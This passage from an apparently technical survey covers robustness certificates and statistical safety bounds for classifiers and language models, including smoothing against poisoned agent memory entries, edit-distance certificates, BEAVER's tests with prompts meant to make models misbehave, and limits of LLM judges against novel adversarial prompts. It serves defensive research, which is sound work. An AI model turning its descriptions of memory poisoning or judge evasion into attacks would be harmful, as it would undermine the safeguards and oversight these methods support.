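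*SMSR* (2026) adapts this kind of argument to AI agents that store text from past sessions and retrieve it later. The attacker controls a limited number of stored entries. If an agent answers from random samples of five out of 50 entries and the attacker controls any three, about 28% of the samples contain at least one of those three. An answer that wins more than 78% of the samples therefore keeps its majority whatever the attacker's entries contain.

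Each of these certificates covers only one type of change, so neither covers a sign that an attacker has both rotated and put a sticker on.

### A worst-case certificate for text

For text, the perturbation region is usually a finite set of edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of characters someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) reports up to 85,686 texts within one edit of a news item in AG-News, a set of articles sorted by topic. Within two edits there can be several billion.

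LipsLev uses the same rule as the earlier Lipschitz certificates, but counts distance in edits. The model turns each character into a list of 150 numbers, applies one convolution and adds up the results. The convolution looks at ten characters at a time, so one edit can affect only a limited part of its output. LipsLev bounds the effect of an edit on each layer, multiplies the bounds, and scales the layers so that one edit changes the margin by at most 1. A text with a margin of 2.4 is therefore safe against any two edits.

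The table shows the results for one edit on the first 1,000 test items, averaged over three trained models. Their clean accuracy was 74.80%.

| Method | Share of texts | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Withstood an attack | 62.20% | 7.32 |
| Proved by checking every edited text | 62.07% | 29.12 |
| Proved by interval bounds | 29.10% | 31.54 |
| Proved by LipsLev | 38.80% | 0.0097 |

Checking every edit gives the true worst-case accuracy, which is unknown for large image classifiers. Here the attack missed errors on only 0.13% of texts, while more than 23% of texts were robust but LipsLev failed to prove it. Nearly all of the gap between attacked and certified accuracy therefore comes from failed proofs. LipsLev is about 3,000 times as fast as the full check and also works for two edits. With two edits, it certified 13.93% of texts, while 46.47% withstood the attack.

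The certificates come with a large loss of accuracy. On SST-2, a set of film review sentences, the same small architecture reached 87.2% with ordinary training and 66.6% with the constraint. Always giving the more common answer scores 55.7%. The method does not cover transformers because they group characters into tokens, which complicates the effect of an edit, and because standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant.

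Certified accuracy for text edits should not reach 100%, because a good classifier has to change its answer when a small edit reverses the meaning. For example, replacing one letter turns "I would now recommend it" into "I would not recommend it".

Smoothing can certify larger text models. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random parts of a text, takes a vote over the shortened versions and certifies an edit distance. If it deletes each word with 90% probability, two replaced words both disappear from 81% of the versions, so replacing them can shift at most 19% of the votes. With seven replaced words, at least one survives in more than half of the versions, so this argument can cover at most six. *CluCERT* (2025) uses smoothing against synonym substitution instead.

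*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) treats text smoothing as a knapsack problem, the task of filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. For the worst possible base model, the limited share of errors falls on the random versions of the text that the attacker's edit makes more likely. The paper also derives limits on what smoothing can certify when the right answer depends on a few words.

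### Statistical certificates for language models

Large language models usually receive a weaker kind of certificate, which covers prompts drawn from a stated distribution. *Lumos* (2025) describes the standard procedure:

1. Draw independent prompts from the distribution.
2. Run the model on each and count the acceptable answers.
3. Calculate a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the true share.

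If all the answers are acceptable, 368 prompts are enough to show with 95% confidence that the share of acceptable answers is at least 99%, using the usual two-sided interval. The number of prompts needed does not depend on the size of the model, although each answer from a larger model takes more computation.

*BEAVER* (2025) applies a version of this to models as large as Llama-3.3-70B. For each sampled prompt, it calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that the model's output breaks a rule, and counts the prompt as risky if that probability is too high. The prompts combine ordinary requests with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. In the secure code test, it certified at least 27% of the prompts as risky for every model, and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B. The certificate shows that these models often fail, which is as useful to a developer as a proof that they rarely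 do. Estimating such a share to within five percentage points takes about 400 prompts.

These certificates stop applying when the system changes. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the error rate of a judge, a language model that checks another model's answers. The bound holds only if the other model's weights, its method of choosing words, its system prompt and the distribution of user prompts stay the same after certification. That distribution can include adversarial prompts, but the bound doesn't cover an attacker who writes a new kind of prompt.

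#### One prompt, many answers

A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt, because it chooses each token at random. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that one fixed prompt produces a harmful answer. Sampling gives a useful upper bound, but the lower bound stays at zero until a harmful answer appears. In the paper's example, sampling found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A higher temperature makes the choice of tokens more random.

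Searching the tree of possible answers can give a better lower bound. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The search favours tokens that move the model's internal state in a direction associated with harmful answers. Adding up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds gives a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful answer. The bound is certain to hold even if the search is poor, provided that the program that labels answers as harmful is right.

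Suppose the search finds three harmful answers with probabilities of 2, 1 and 0.5 in 10 million. The total risk per request is then at least 3.5 in 10 million. Each request produces an independent answer, so by the formula for repeated tries, a million requests with this prompt have at least a 29% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The search gives no upper bound, so it can prove that a risk exists but not that it is small.

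### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested alternatives to plain sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs, such as strings of code, and estimated how often the model would choose a particular next token. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with 4.3 billion runs, but allowed each estimator only 65,536 runs.

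Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat plain sampling at estimating the probability that a model outputs a particular token, and importance sampling did better overall. Importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the token, but activation extrapolation does not. One version of activation extrapolation splits the model's final internal state into two parts, treats them as independent, and combines parts from different runs, which turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion combinations.

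Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returns zero, which made the original score infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu use a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and needs no adjustment.

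They also adapt multi-level splitting to the model's internal states, which, unlike text, vary continuously. On the same small models, splitting was more accurate on average than combining parts of states, which tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities. But splitting produced more scattered estimates, some of them far too low, so combining parts scored better when underestimates were penalised heavily. A developer who worries about missing a catastrophic failure may therefore prefer combining parts, even though it is less accurate on average.

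Neither method gives a guarantee. The splitting method draws samples from a distribution fitted to the observed internal states, and that distribution may be wrong in the rare cases that matter. The tests also cover only single tokens from small models, not harmful answers from large ones.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table sets the main guarantees side by side. All of them apply to one fixed model, so retraining it means certifying it again.

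| Guarantee | Threat covered | Main assumptions | Cost | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by a verifier | Any change in the region, including an attacker's | The region includes every change the attacker can make | Up to 1,000 seconds per image, and training for verification | A change outside the region, a rounding error or a bug |
| Lipschitz certificate | Any change within the certified radius | A valid Lipschitz constant for the network | One run per input, but a special architecture and lower accuracy | A larger or different change, or a rounding error |
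| Randomized smoothing | Any change within the certified radius | The system uses the vote, with fresh noise | About two minutes per ImageNet image | A larger change, using the base model alone, or an unlucky sample |
| Upper bound on the failure probability from plain sampling | Random changes, including a limited number of random tries | Independent changes from a known distribution | About three million runs per image for a bound of one in a million | An attacker who searches, or different noise |
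| Multi-level splitting estimate | Random changes that very rarely cause errors | The samples can reach the errors | Thousands to millions of runs per image | An isolated pocket of errors, an attacker who searches, or different noise |
| Failure rate of a whole system | Ordinary use | A correct operational profile and fault tree | Data from real use and a hazard analysis | New conditions, or one cause that disables several components |
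| Statistical certificate for a language model | Prompts from the tested distribution | Independent prompts and correct judgements of the answers | 368 prompts without a failure to show 99% | New kinds of prompt, or a changed system prompt or temperature |
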